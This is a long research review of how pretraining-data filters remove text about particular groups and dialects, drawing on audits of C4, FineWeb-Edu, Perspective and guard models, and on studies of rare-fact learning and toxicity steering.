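Error is harder to separate from base rates with quality classifiers because quality has no agreed definition. Rural students' articles may be worse by some standard, for example because the students have fewer teachers to edit them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's scores with other standards. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, the scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question.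 So the classifier doesn't measure factual accuracy and barely measures writing skill. To test whether rural articles are worse, editors could grade the school articles without seeing where they came from. If the gap were smaller in the editors' grades than in the classifier's scores, the excess would be error by the editors' standard.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the approach from schools to 10.3 million websites. They used each site's "about" page to learn who ran it, where, and what it covered, then tested ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. Each classifier favoured pages that resembled its reference texts. One modelled on GPT-3's kept 38% of pages by news correspondents when set to keep only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, and removed 33% of pages by home inspectors when set to remove the bottom tenth. A classifier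 that used only Wikipedia as its reference removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma", twice the average rate. Pages from less prestigious occupations did slightly worse with all the quality classifiers.

All the filters tended to favour pages by individuals over pages by organisations, contrary to the idea that filters favour institutions over ordinary people. The organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. A common set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages.

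*AboutMe* also reports that one language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in subject matter rather than detector error, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about products and equipment, a topic that scored badly everywhere. When Lucy and colleagues used regression to control for topic and length, Asian pages still had the lowest scores from the language detectors. For the quality classifiers, topic mattered more than region.

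The study examined the paragraphs that language detectors had labeled non-English and found that some pages did mix English with Chinese or another language. On others, the detector had mislabeled English text because it contained foreign names. The study probably understates the problem because it left out any page that an initial detector rated as unlikely to be English.

### What newer classifiers improved

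Sabadin and colleagues ran five openly available systems on HateCheck, a set of test sentences in which hateful and harmless examples share much of their vocabulary. The harmless ones include quotations of abuse by people objecting to it, swearing with no target, and reclaimed slurs. The researchers set these against implicit hate, meaning hateful statements with no slurs or swearing. Three of the systems were guard models, language models trained to spot unsafe requests to a chatbot. Their results in English were:

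| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ranking score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The ranking score is the chance that a system rates a random piece of implicit hate above a random harmless sentence. On a comparable measure, human annotators reached 0.99. The guard models are clearly better than the word list and the older kind of classifier at telling the two apart. PolyGuard has the highest ranking score, but it also flags the most harmless sentences. With a higher threshold it could flag fewer of them, but it would miss more hate.

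The improvement doesn't extend to every language. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, the two larger guard models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, barely above chance. The exact numbers deserve some caution because two of the three researchers work for a company that sells moderation software, and the guard models were built for a different task. However, the errors resemble those in earlier studies.

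Commercial services vary even more, so a developer's choice of classifier can matter as much as the decision to use one. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2024) audited five services and found that all of them wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. Google's moderation service flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people in a partly machine-written dataset, half of which were harmless. Across the whole dataset, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Amazon's service did much better on a set of real online comments, wrongly flagging 7.5% of harmless comments and missing 8.1% of hateful ones.

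There is less sign of progress on dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, gave African American English 1.8 times the average toxicity score of standard English, and 8.8 times the average score for "identity hate". These gaps show error only if the texts in the two dialects mean the same thing. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used matched texts to test reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. On average, the models were 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for African American Language than for mainstream white English, and they often preferred the mainstream version. Reward models don't filter pretraining data, but developers now also use language models to grade web pages, and those graders could have the same bias. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines how pretraining data represents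 African American Language.

### The end of the Perspective API

Researchers have little time left to check the earlier results, because Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. It says demand for a standalone service of this kind has fallen.

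*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found 29 that used it to filter training data. The service had long been unreliable for this purpose because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When another team rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A developer using the same threshold at two times could therefore have deleted quite different text.

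Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of any input, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention. A developer who submitted whole web pages would have filtered them by their opening lines.

Jigsaw never published who its annotators were or exactly how they worked. Outsiders can measure how often Perspective wrongly flags African American English, but they can't tell whether those errors come from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to keep some comparisons possible, and they have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines.

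The obvious replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its developers warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's free moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did. Some guard models let developers write their own definition of abuse, which could exempt reclaimed slurs or quoted insults. But two developers using the same model may then delete different text, and outsiders can't check either filter unless the developers publish their definitions.

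## Whose mentions are removed, and what text about them is left?

Error rates on test sentences can't show how much real text about a group disappears. For that, researchers have to run filters on a sample of the web and count what goes and what stays. Several teams have done this for English text. (For images with captions, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found no earlier audit on a large scale.)

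### What C4's blocklist removed

C4's blocklist deleted about 30 million documents. Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 of them and used an algorithm to sort it into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, which implies that about 20 million of the deleted documents fell outside the sexual clusters. The other clusters covered topics such as medicine, law, politics, religion, video games and infant care. Some consisted of hate speech, and a cluster's topic describes only its typical document, so not all of the 20 million were harmless.

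The researchers then searched for 22 identity terms and calculated the PMI between each term and deletion. The highest scores were for the sexual orientation terms "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual". The high score for "heterosexual" suggests that the blocklist filters out text more for its sexual subject matter than for mentioning a minority. Words for race and ethnicity scored lower, but those scores are harder to interpret because the search counted every "black" and "white", so pages about black cars and white walls dilute any effect on pages about people.

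Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or not sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage and relationships. With so few documents, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The same figures mean that 78% of the deleted documents mentioning "lesbian" and 64% of those mentioning "gay" were offensive or sexual. So the blocklist deleted some ordinary writing about lesbians, but it very probably made pornography a smaller share of the remaining text that mentions them, because few pornographic pages contain none of the listed words. Nobody counted the ordinary pages that survived, so the size of the change is unknown.

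The blocklist also affected how T5, a Google language model, splits up words. Its developers built its vocabulary from the filtered text, so the vocabulary has no entry for "sex", and T5 processes the word as "s" followed by "ex".

### What developers disclose

Anyone can repeat that audit, because C4 exists both with and without the blocklist. Few other corpora allow such an audit. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 model reports and found eight ways developers try to keep harmful text out of training data. Besides blocklists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers, some developers use only trusted sources such as Wikipedia, follow links that Reddit users have upvoted, ban whole websites, ask people to review the data, or cite their own safety policy.

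The reports on ten model families, among them GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no such measure. Gemma's report covers the subject in one short paragraph. Stranisci and Hardmeier see a decline in openness. In their account, developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text, a later generation published its filters, and most recent developers have kept theirs private. The review names only the developers of Dolma, an open corpus, as having tested their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. The review covers reports only up to 2024, so it leaves out the fuller accounts that came with Apertus, Olmo 3 and Beam.

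### Mentions of named people

Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on the same text, so the filters can be compared. They drew five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. Software picked out people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, to find each person's gender and origin. The researchers sorted the people into Western and "post-colonial" men and women. The post-colonial groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

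An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions. Western men accounted for 67% of them and women of either origin for 21%, so the imbalance was large before any of the seven filters ran. The filters then removed these shares of each group's mentions:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
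| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

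For each of the two word lists and three toxicity classifiers, the group that lost the largest share of its mentions was a group of women, usually Western women. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at four times the rate for Western men. But these filters removed so little that they hardly changed who appears in the text. C4's blocklist, the strictest of the five, lowered women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%.

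The quality classifiers had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. The classifier modelled on pages linked from Reddit raised women's share from 21.5% to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier set this result aside because quality classifiers don't detect harm, and they conclude that filtering systematically makes women more underrepresented. That fairly describes the harm filters, but a model trains on what the whole pipeline leaves, and a pipeline with both kinds of filter could easily raise women's share.

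These counts cover text that mentions women, whoever wrote it, so they don't measure how often filters remove text written by women. Lucy and colleagues looked instead at who runs each website, and found that quality filters remove text from different roles and occupations at different rates.

In some pipelines, the harm filters would remove more text than the table shows. The researchers applied them to single sentences, while C4's developers deleted any document that contained a listed word. That rule removed 21% of C4's tokens, several times the percentages in the top row. The researchers applied the quality classifiers to documents, so part of the difference between the two kinds of filter comes from comparing sentence deletion with document deletion.

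Women have higher removal rates partly because the harm filters disproportionately flag those in certain occupations. For men, the most flagged occupations were nearly the same as the most common ones in the sample. For Western women, the most flagged occupation was "pornographic actor", which wasn't among their five most common. For post-colonial women, "model" was among the five most flagged occupations but wasn't one of their most common.

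Deleting these sentences weakens the link between women and pornography in the remaining text, because mentions of women in that context are removed at the highest rate. Many people would consider that an improvement, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals aren't necessarily harmful, although they also leave fewer mentions of the performers. The size of the effect is uncertain because they ranked occupations without publishing counts. It can't be large in this sample, since even C4's blocklist kept 95.8% of Western women's mentions.

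Some other removals look like mistakes. The most common matches for C4's blocklist were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the study names a person, so some of the deleted sentences are probably about men named Dick. One of the most common matches for Hatebase, which is meant to list slurs, was "married to", a phrase common in harmless biographies.

The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences for deletion. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences at a threshold of 0.8, and Profanity-check also flagged 90% of them. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, but Profanity-check flagged only 36% of those. Dolma's classifier and Profanity-check remove a similar amount of text, but a developer who switches from one to the other deletes mostly different text.

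All these results concern people with a Wikidata entry, and Wikidata covers more men than women and more Westerners than people from elsewhere. The study doesn't count mentions of unnamed people, such as "a trans woman in Tegucigalpa".

### Transgender people, women and Central Americans

Stranisci and colleagues closed part of that gap by also searching for words for gender identities and nationalities. They tested four pretraining filters, including HateBERT, a classifier whose developers trained it further on posts from banned Reddit communities. They report what share of sentences each filter flagged:

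| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The study describes these percentages as shares of the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, not of all sentences that mention each group. The 76.8% for transgender mentions therefore means that when such a sentence is flagged, C4's blocklist is usually one of the filters that flagged it. Most sentences about transgender people may trigger none of the filters.

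A blocklist's share of all flagged sentences can misrank groups by how much the blocklist removes. Suppose that, out of 10,000 sentences about Norwegians, a blocklist flags 90 and another filter flags 10 others. The blocklist's share is 90%. Out of 10,000 sentences about Peruvians, the blocklist flags 300 and the other filter flags 300 others. The blocklist's share is only 50%, even though it removed more than three times as many sentences about Peruvians.

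The figure for Central America largely follows from this arithmetic. If every sentence in the set was flagged by at least one filter, and the other three filters together flagged at most 8.7% of the sentences about Central Americans, then C4's blocklist must have flagged at least 91.3% of them. That would be true whether the blocklist removed half of all text about Central Americans or almost none of it.

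By the same reasoning, the four rates for any group must add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%, so at least a fifth of those sentences can't have been flagged by any of the four filters. The description of the set and the published rates therefore can't both be right. The larger gaps may well be in the right direction, but the exact percentages deserve little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

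The study also tested three chatbot guardrails, whose verdicts didn't determine which sentences entered the set. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the Central American sentences and 26.2% of those about other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of the Central American ones. When a list of sexual words and two guardrails agree on nearly every sentence, a likely explanation is that many of the sentences come from a few similar sources, such as pornographic listings. (The United Nations scheme that the study follows counts Mexico as part of Central America.)

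The sample sizes don't rule this out. The study has 9,975 sentences for 17 world regions and requires only 50 for a region to enter the main analysis, but its results don't give the number for Central America. Its confidence intervals for flag rates treat each sentence as independent, even if dozens come from the same page. The gender comparisons use far more sentences, with 47,031 for transgender and cisgender mentions and 70,925 for the five gender categories.

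C4's blocklist flagged transgender mentions much more often than cisgender ones, but Dolma's classifier and Hatebase flagged them slightly less often, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The rest of the gap between the two groups comes from guardrails, which don't select pretraining data. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters and guardrails consistently over-flag transgender people, but the table supports a narrower conclusion about pretraining filters.

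The study's human judgements aren't enough to determine how many of the transgender flags were mistakes. The two students who would have kept 88.5% of filter-flagged text read only 500 sentences, and the study doesn't break down their answers by group. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but two people who keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. A standard measure that corrects for this put their agreement at 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

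The students also weighed the harm of keeping each text against the harm of removing it, so they could keep a sentence they found objectionable. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, including an explanation, flagged by Dolma's classifier, of how doctors examine warts. They wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities and to keep 22 others so that sex workers would stay visible. One sentence they kept was an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, which a developer could reasonably delete as spam without taking a view on sex work.

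### What remains of African American Language

Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to estimate the dialect of each document. They found that C4's blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English.

*Data Caricatures* applies the same dialect model to 12 pretraining corpora and uses the term African American Language (AAL). C4 has 447,032 AAL documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a 37% drop. Across the corpora, AAL's share of documents ranges from 0.007% in the public part of RedPajama to 0.18% in the very lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. The share is only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which the study treats as a separate baseline because of its educational focus.

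Many of these differences come from the choice of sources as well as from filters. Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu better isolates the effect of filtering, because FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb. AAL's share falls from about 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, while the total text shrinks to about 9% of its original size. If the educational filter kept documents and tokens at similar rates, it kept roughly 0.3% of the AAL documents.

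All of these counts depend on the dialect model, which is unreliable on web pages. Three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics checked 1,054 C4 texts. They found recognizable features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the model gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23.0% of those it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The check left out documents that the model rated below 50%, which make up most of the total.

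So C4 probably contains even less AAL than the counts suggest, unless the model also misses a lot of it. The removal rates of 37% and 42% are uncertain too, since they partly measure how often the blocklist deletes keyword lists and lyrics pages. They may be too high or too low for text that people wrote in the dialect.

The AAL text that survives filtering is an odd selection. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 share a run of eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics. Eight tokens are only about six words, so some of these matches will be everyday phrases, but the search also misses lyrics with altered spellings or censored words. The researchers stress that lyrics are a real part of Black culture, but few people talk to a doctor or a chatbot the way lyrics are written.

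Of the C4 texts in which the annotators found features of AAL, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have a human author. Others came from company accounts that imitated the dialect, for example by inviting customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Some texts that the dialect model had classified as AAL were in other varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole.

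The annotators also judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 to be inappropriate for a language model to produce, and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes. The stereotype figure is close to meaningless because agreement between pairs of annotators, corrected for chance, was −0.02, slightly worse than random answers would give. Agreement on appropriateness was only 0.19. Each comparison used about 14 texts, so even the level of disagreement is uncertain. The annotators agreed fairly well (0.62) on whether a native speaker had written a text.

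The blocklist seems to have improved the mix of AAL documents somewhat while making them scarcer. Nearly 15% of them overlap with lyrics without the blocklist, compared with 12% with it. Together with the document counts, this implies that the blocklist kept about half of the documents with lyrics and 65% of the rest. The annotators also judged fewer texts inappropriate or stereotyping in the filtered version. But the blocklist changed which features of AAL grammar appear most often. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", as in "he running", were the most common before filtering and much less prominent afterwards.

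Newer filters may not treat the dialect much better. *Data Caricatures* tests 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on 235,490 AAL documents from RedPajama-v2 and the same number in mainstream white English. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference for good writing. But the test counted documents as AAL only if the dialect model rated them at least 80% likely to be AAL. In C4, the native speakers usually found no AAL in documents rated that high. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the lower scores may be largely due to keyword lists. The AAL documents were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens against 785.

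A second test avoids this problem for speech by using transcripts of interviews with AAL speakers, along with tweets and lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. But transcripts are rare on the web, so filters that favour natural speech have little of it to select. *Data Caricatures* suggests that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

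### Dating sites and educational pages

Religious groups have plenty of text in FineWeb, but much of it seems to come from an unexpected source. Penedo and colleagues used TF-IDF on a sample of about 10 billion tokens to find which words are characteristic of documents that mention a given religion. TF-IDF scores a word higher the more often it appears in a document and lower the more documents contain it.

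| Documents that mention | Score of that word itself | Score of "dating" |
|---|---|---|
| jewish | 0.128 | 0.212 |
| christian | 0.077 | 0.192 |
| muslim | 0.115 | 0.164 |
| hindu | 0.129 | 0.146 |
| buddhist | 0.169 | 0.133 |
| atheist | 0.095 | 0.009 |

For four of the five religions, "dating" scores higher than the religion's own name, and "singles", "online" and "personals" also score highly. The exception is atheists, whose documents feature words such as "god", "religion" and "church". FineWeb's developers had already banned adult sites and removed repetitive pages, so these dating pages had passed those filters. The scores don't measure what share of the documents are from dating sites, because a page that repeats "jewish dating" many times counts for more than one that uses the phrase once.

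The educational filter used to make FineWeb-Edu removed about 91% of FineWeb's tokens. It weakened these links, presumably because a dating site is unlikely to score well for educational value. It also changed the text about women and men. In FineWeb, words associated with "woman" include "police", "love", "dating" and "family". In FineWeb-Edu, they include "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother" and "children", while "man" is associated with "god", "war" and "king". Women appear less often as people to date and relatively more often as patients and mothers.

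That follows from the subjects the filter keeps at higher rates. Penedo and colleagues grouped 50,000 documents from each dataset by topic. Education, history, culture and politics made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu, and business, entertainment, travel and property a smaller one. Women are prominent in medical writing and men in the history of wars and kingdoms, so a larger share for those subjects strengthens both sets of associations even if the filter applies the same standard to text about men and women.

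The researchers also compared what the two datasets cover by training a model on each and measuring how well it predicts text from other sources. They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a higher number means worse predictions. The last two rows show results for text from forums known for hostility to women.

| Test text | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu | Increase |
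|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 | 133% |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 99 | 192 | 95% |
| A "red pill" forum | 34 | 43 | 27% |
| An incel forum | 18 | 21 | 14% |

The educational filter reduced coverage of the hostile forums, but it reduced coverage of African American tweets far more. Most of the drop for these tweets is probably due to their format, since educational pages don't look like tweets and predictions of white-aligned tweets also became much worse. The difference between the two sets of tweets is better evidence of an effect on the dialect itself.

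### "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4

Dodge and colleagues found that in C4, emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive more often than those near "Arab". The gap was 7.5 percentage points with the list of positive and negative words they trusted most, and 2.0 and 1.4 points with two other lists. The direction was the same with all three, but the size depended heavily on the list.

The gap also depends on the news outlet. In New York Times articles within C4, 74.0% of the loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 69.5% near "Arab". In Al Jazeera articles, the figures were 42.5% and 42.8%, a difference well within the margin of error given only about 1,600 loaded words near "Jewish". Al Jazeera's text is much more negative about both, presumably because it often reports on wars.

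A filter that deleted Al Jazeera would therefore make the text about both groups more positive, even if neither word triggered it. Whether the gap grew or shrank would depend on how much of the text about each group came from Al Jazeera. The effect of C4's own filters on the gap is unknown, because Dodge and colleagues measured the gap only in the filtered corpus. They also counted words for just two of the 15 ethnicities they had tested in a question-answering model. They left out "African", which had the worst results, because a simple search can't separate it from "African-American".

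### When does a filter remove most of the text about a group?

A toxicity classifier rarely removes most of the documents about a group on its own. Apertus's filter deletes 5% of documents, so it would have to delete documents about a group at ten times that rate to remove half of them. C4's blocklist, a cruder tool, deleted documents classed as African American English at about five and a half times its average rate and still left more than half of them.

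A blocklist can remove almost all text about a subject if the subject's usual name is on the list. C4 excludes every page that contains the word "sex", and therefore almost everything written in English about sex education or sex discrimination. A model trained only on C4 could learn about these subjects only from pages that don't use the word.

A strict quality filter normally removes most of the text. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb, so half of the text about a group would remain only if it were kept at nearly six times the average rate. For most groups and subjects, it is therefore true but unremarkable that a filter removed most of the text about them, because the same is true of nearly everything else.

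A group can lose most of its documents and still appear in most of the same contexts. A group with 10,000 documents would have about 900 left, and if the filter treated all contexts alike, the mix would hardly change. A group with 150 documents would have about 13 left. If 15 of the original 150 were memoirs, there would be a one in four chance that none survived, even if the filter treated all contexts alike. But FineWeb-Edu's filter favours history over entertainment, and it kept almost none of the documents classed as AAL.

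None of these audits sorted documents about a group by context both before and after a strict quality filter. FineWeb and its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu, are both public, so researchers could label a few thousand documents from each about a group such as deaf people, then estimate what share of the memoirs, medical pages and news articles the filter kept.

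## What does a model learn about a concept it rarely sees?

Suppose a filter leaves 13 documents about a village, nine of them burglary reports, and someone asks the model what people there do at weekends. If the model doesn't know, it may give an answer that would suit any village, describe the market in a better-documented town nearby, or repeat the contexts it has seen and talk about burglary. Only this last answer directly reflects the skewed mix that the keep-rate formula describes. Nine more burglary reports would teach the model some facts about the village, but would also make that answer more likely.

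### Facts that few documents mention

Lack of knowledge is the easiest of these failures to measure. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions and counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000, a gain of at least 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The rare questions don't seem to be inherently harder, since people given the background text for a similar set did best on the rarest questions.

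The team then trained a smaller model on C4, and another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did about equally badly on questions that had few. So a filter can't remove much factual knowledge about the rarest entities, because the model would hardly have learned it anyway. The loss is probably greater for entities with enough text to learn from before filtering and too little afterwards.

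Newer models recall more facts, but they are still less accurate on rare entities than on popular ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of long answers, and GPT-5 got between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. The paper found no clear bias by region. Models also differ in how their answers change for less popular entities. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the known facts about the least popular entities and 47% for the most popular. But 69% of its statements about the least popular entities were right, compared with 62% for the most popular, so it seems to make fewer claims when it can recall less. DeepSeek V3.2 was less accurate on the least popular entities, with 37% of its statements right, compared with 48% for the most popular.

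A document can help a model learn a fact without stating it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reran short stretches of the pretraining of two OLMo 2 models. They picked facts that the models had learned during those stretches and replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either half, this advantage disappeared. Some of the knowledge that survived the first replacement may have come from earlier training, but documents that mention only one half evidently matter too. A filter that deletes a document for its language may therefore weaken a model's knowledge of facts that the document doesn't state.

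### Superposition and entanglement

The accuracy of a model's answers doesn't show how it stores a concept. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. Some properties of the text, called features, seem to correspond to directions in this space. If moving a point in one direction makes the output more toxic, moving it in the opposite direction should make the output less toxic.

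A network may need to store more features than it has dimensions. It can do so through superposition, in which the features' directions overlap instead of all being at right angles. This overlap causes interference, so pushing the model's activations along one feature's direction also moves them along others.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure the overlap with what they call entanglement. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is

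Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

For vectors of length 1, this product is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to every other feature, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another feature. The measure uses the absolute value because two features that point in opposite directions also share a line, so changing one always changes the other.

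Three features in a flat plane can't all avoid each other. If they spread out evenly, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move closer together, the third can have less, at their expense. For N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the highest entanglement among them is always at least

√[ (N − M) / ((N − 1) × M) ]

Li, Chen and colleagues tested how this depends on the amount of data, using a tiny network with four dimensions. Three generators, each with its own four sequences of symbols, produced the training text. Each sequence counted as a feature, so there were 12 features in four dimensions, and the lower bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The researchers made one generator rarer than the others, varied how much text it contributed, and trained ten networks on each dataset.

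The common features had an average entanglement of about 0.8, so the networks packed them far less efficiently than the bound allows. The rare features started higher and fell towards 0.8 as their data increased. Since entanglement can't exceed 1, the improvement was at most about 0.2. Still, it supports the idea that a network gives a rare feature less dedicated space.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from real models. It tests whether, for a given type of fact, a single linear calculation can replace the model's own way of getting from subject to answer, such as from any country to its capital. The researchers used the calculation to edit what the model had stored about one subject, for example so that it would name the trumpeter Miles Davis's instrument as the guitar. For a given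 type of fact, these edits worked more than 90% of the time once subject and answer had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B's training text, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. It made no difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

Under a filter that keeps 9% of the text, a type of fact that averages 5,000 co-occurrences would drop to 450, below all three thresholds. The model could still answer correctly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average and the edits worked 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues didn't vary the data, so the thresholds describe a correlation. They left out stereotypes, such as the link between pilots and men, because factual relations are much easier to count accurately.

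These measurements could help with auditing, since most developers don't publish their filters. A statistical model trained on data from OLMo-7B used the quality of these linear calculations to predict how often answers appeared in GPT-J's training text. About 65% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, and some of the others were much further off. The method is therefore too crude to detect a filter that halves the text about one group.

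### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues next tested whether toxicity behaves like the rare feature in their small network. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The forum's share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

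The researchers tested how clearly the models represented toxicity by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the outputs of individual attention heads, which are small components of a layer. Each probe classified statements from the ToxiGen dataset as toxic or harmless. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text in the training data than with none, but more heads had unusually high accuracy. This matters because the researchers later steered the models through the most accurate heads.

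Steering shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Li, Chen and colleagues applied it to 30 attention heads at three strengths, and also tried prompting the model for respectful output. The Perspective API scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. In the table, higher loss means worse predictions of ordinary web text.

| 4chan share and treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
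|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0%, prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 0%, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0%, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0%, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10%, prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10%, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10%, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10%, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

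Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the model trained only on C4, so filtering out the forum did reduce toxicity. But weak steering lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the C4 model, at almost the same loss. Strong steering lowered the score further, to 2.6, but raised the loss to 3.23, which makes the comparison less even.

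The 4chan model's advantage is less consistent on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences chosen to provoke abuse. With weak steering, the two models' scores are only about five points apart. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the other model lead to about the same loss, and in that comparison the model without 4chan scores slightly better (13.3 against 14.3, where lower is better). The benefit may be larger on ToxiGen because the probes were trained on it.

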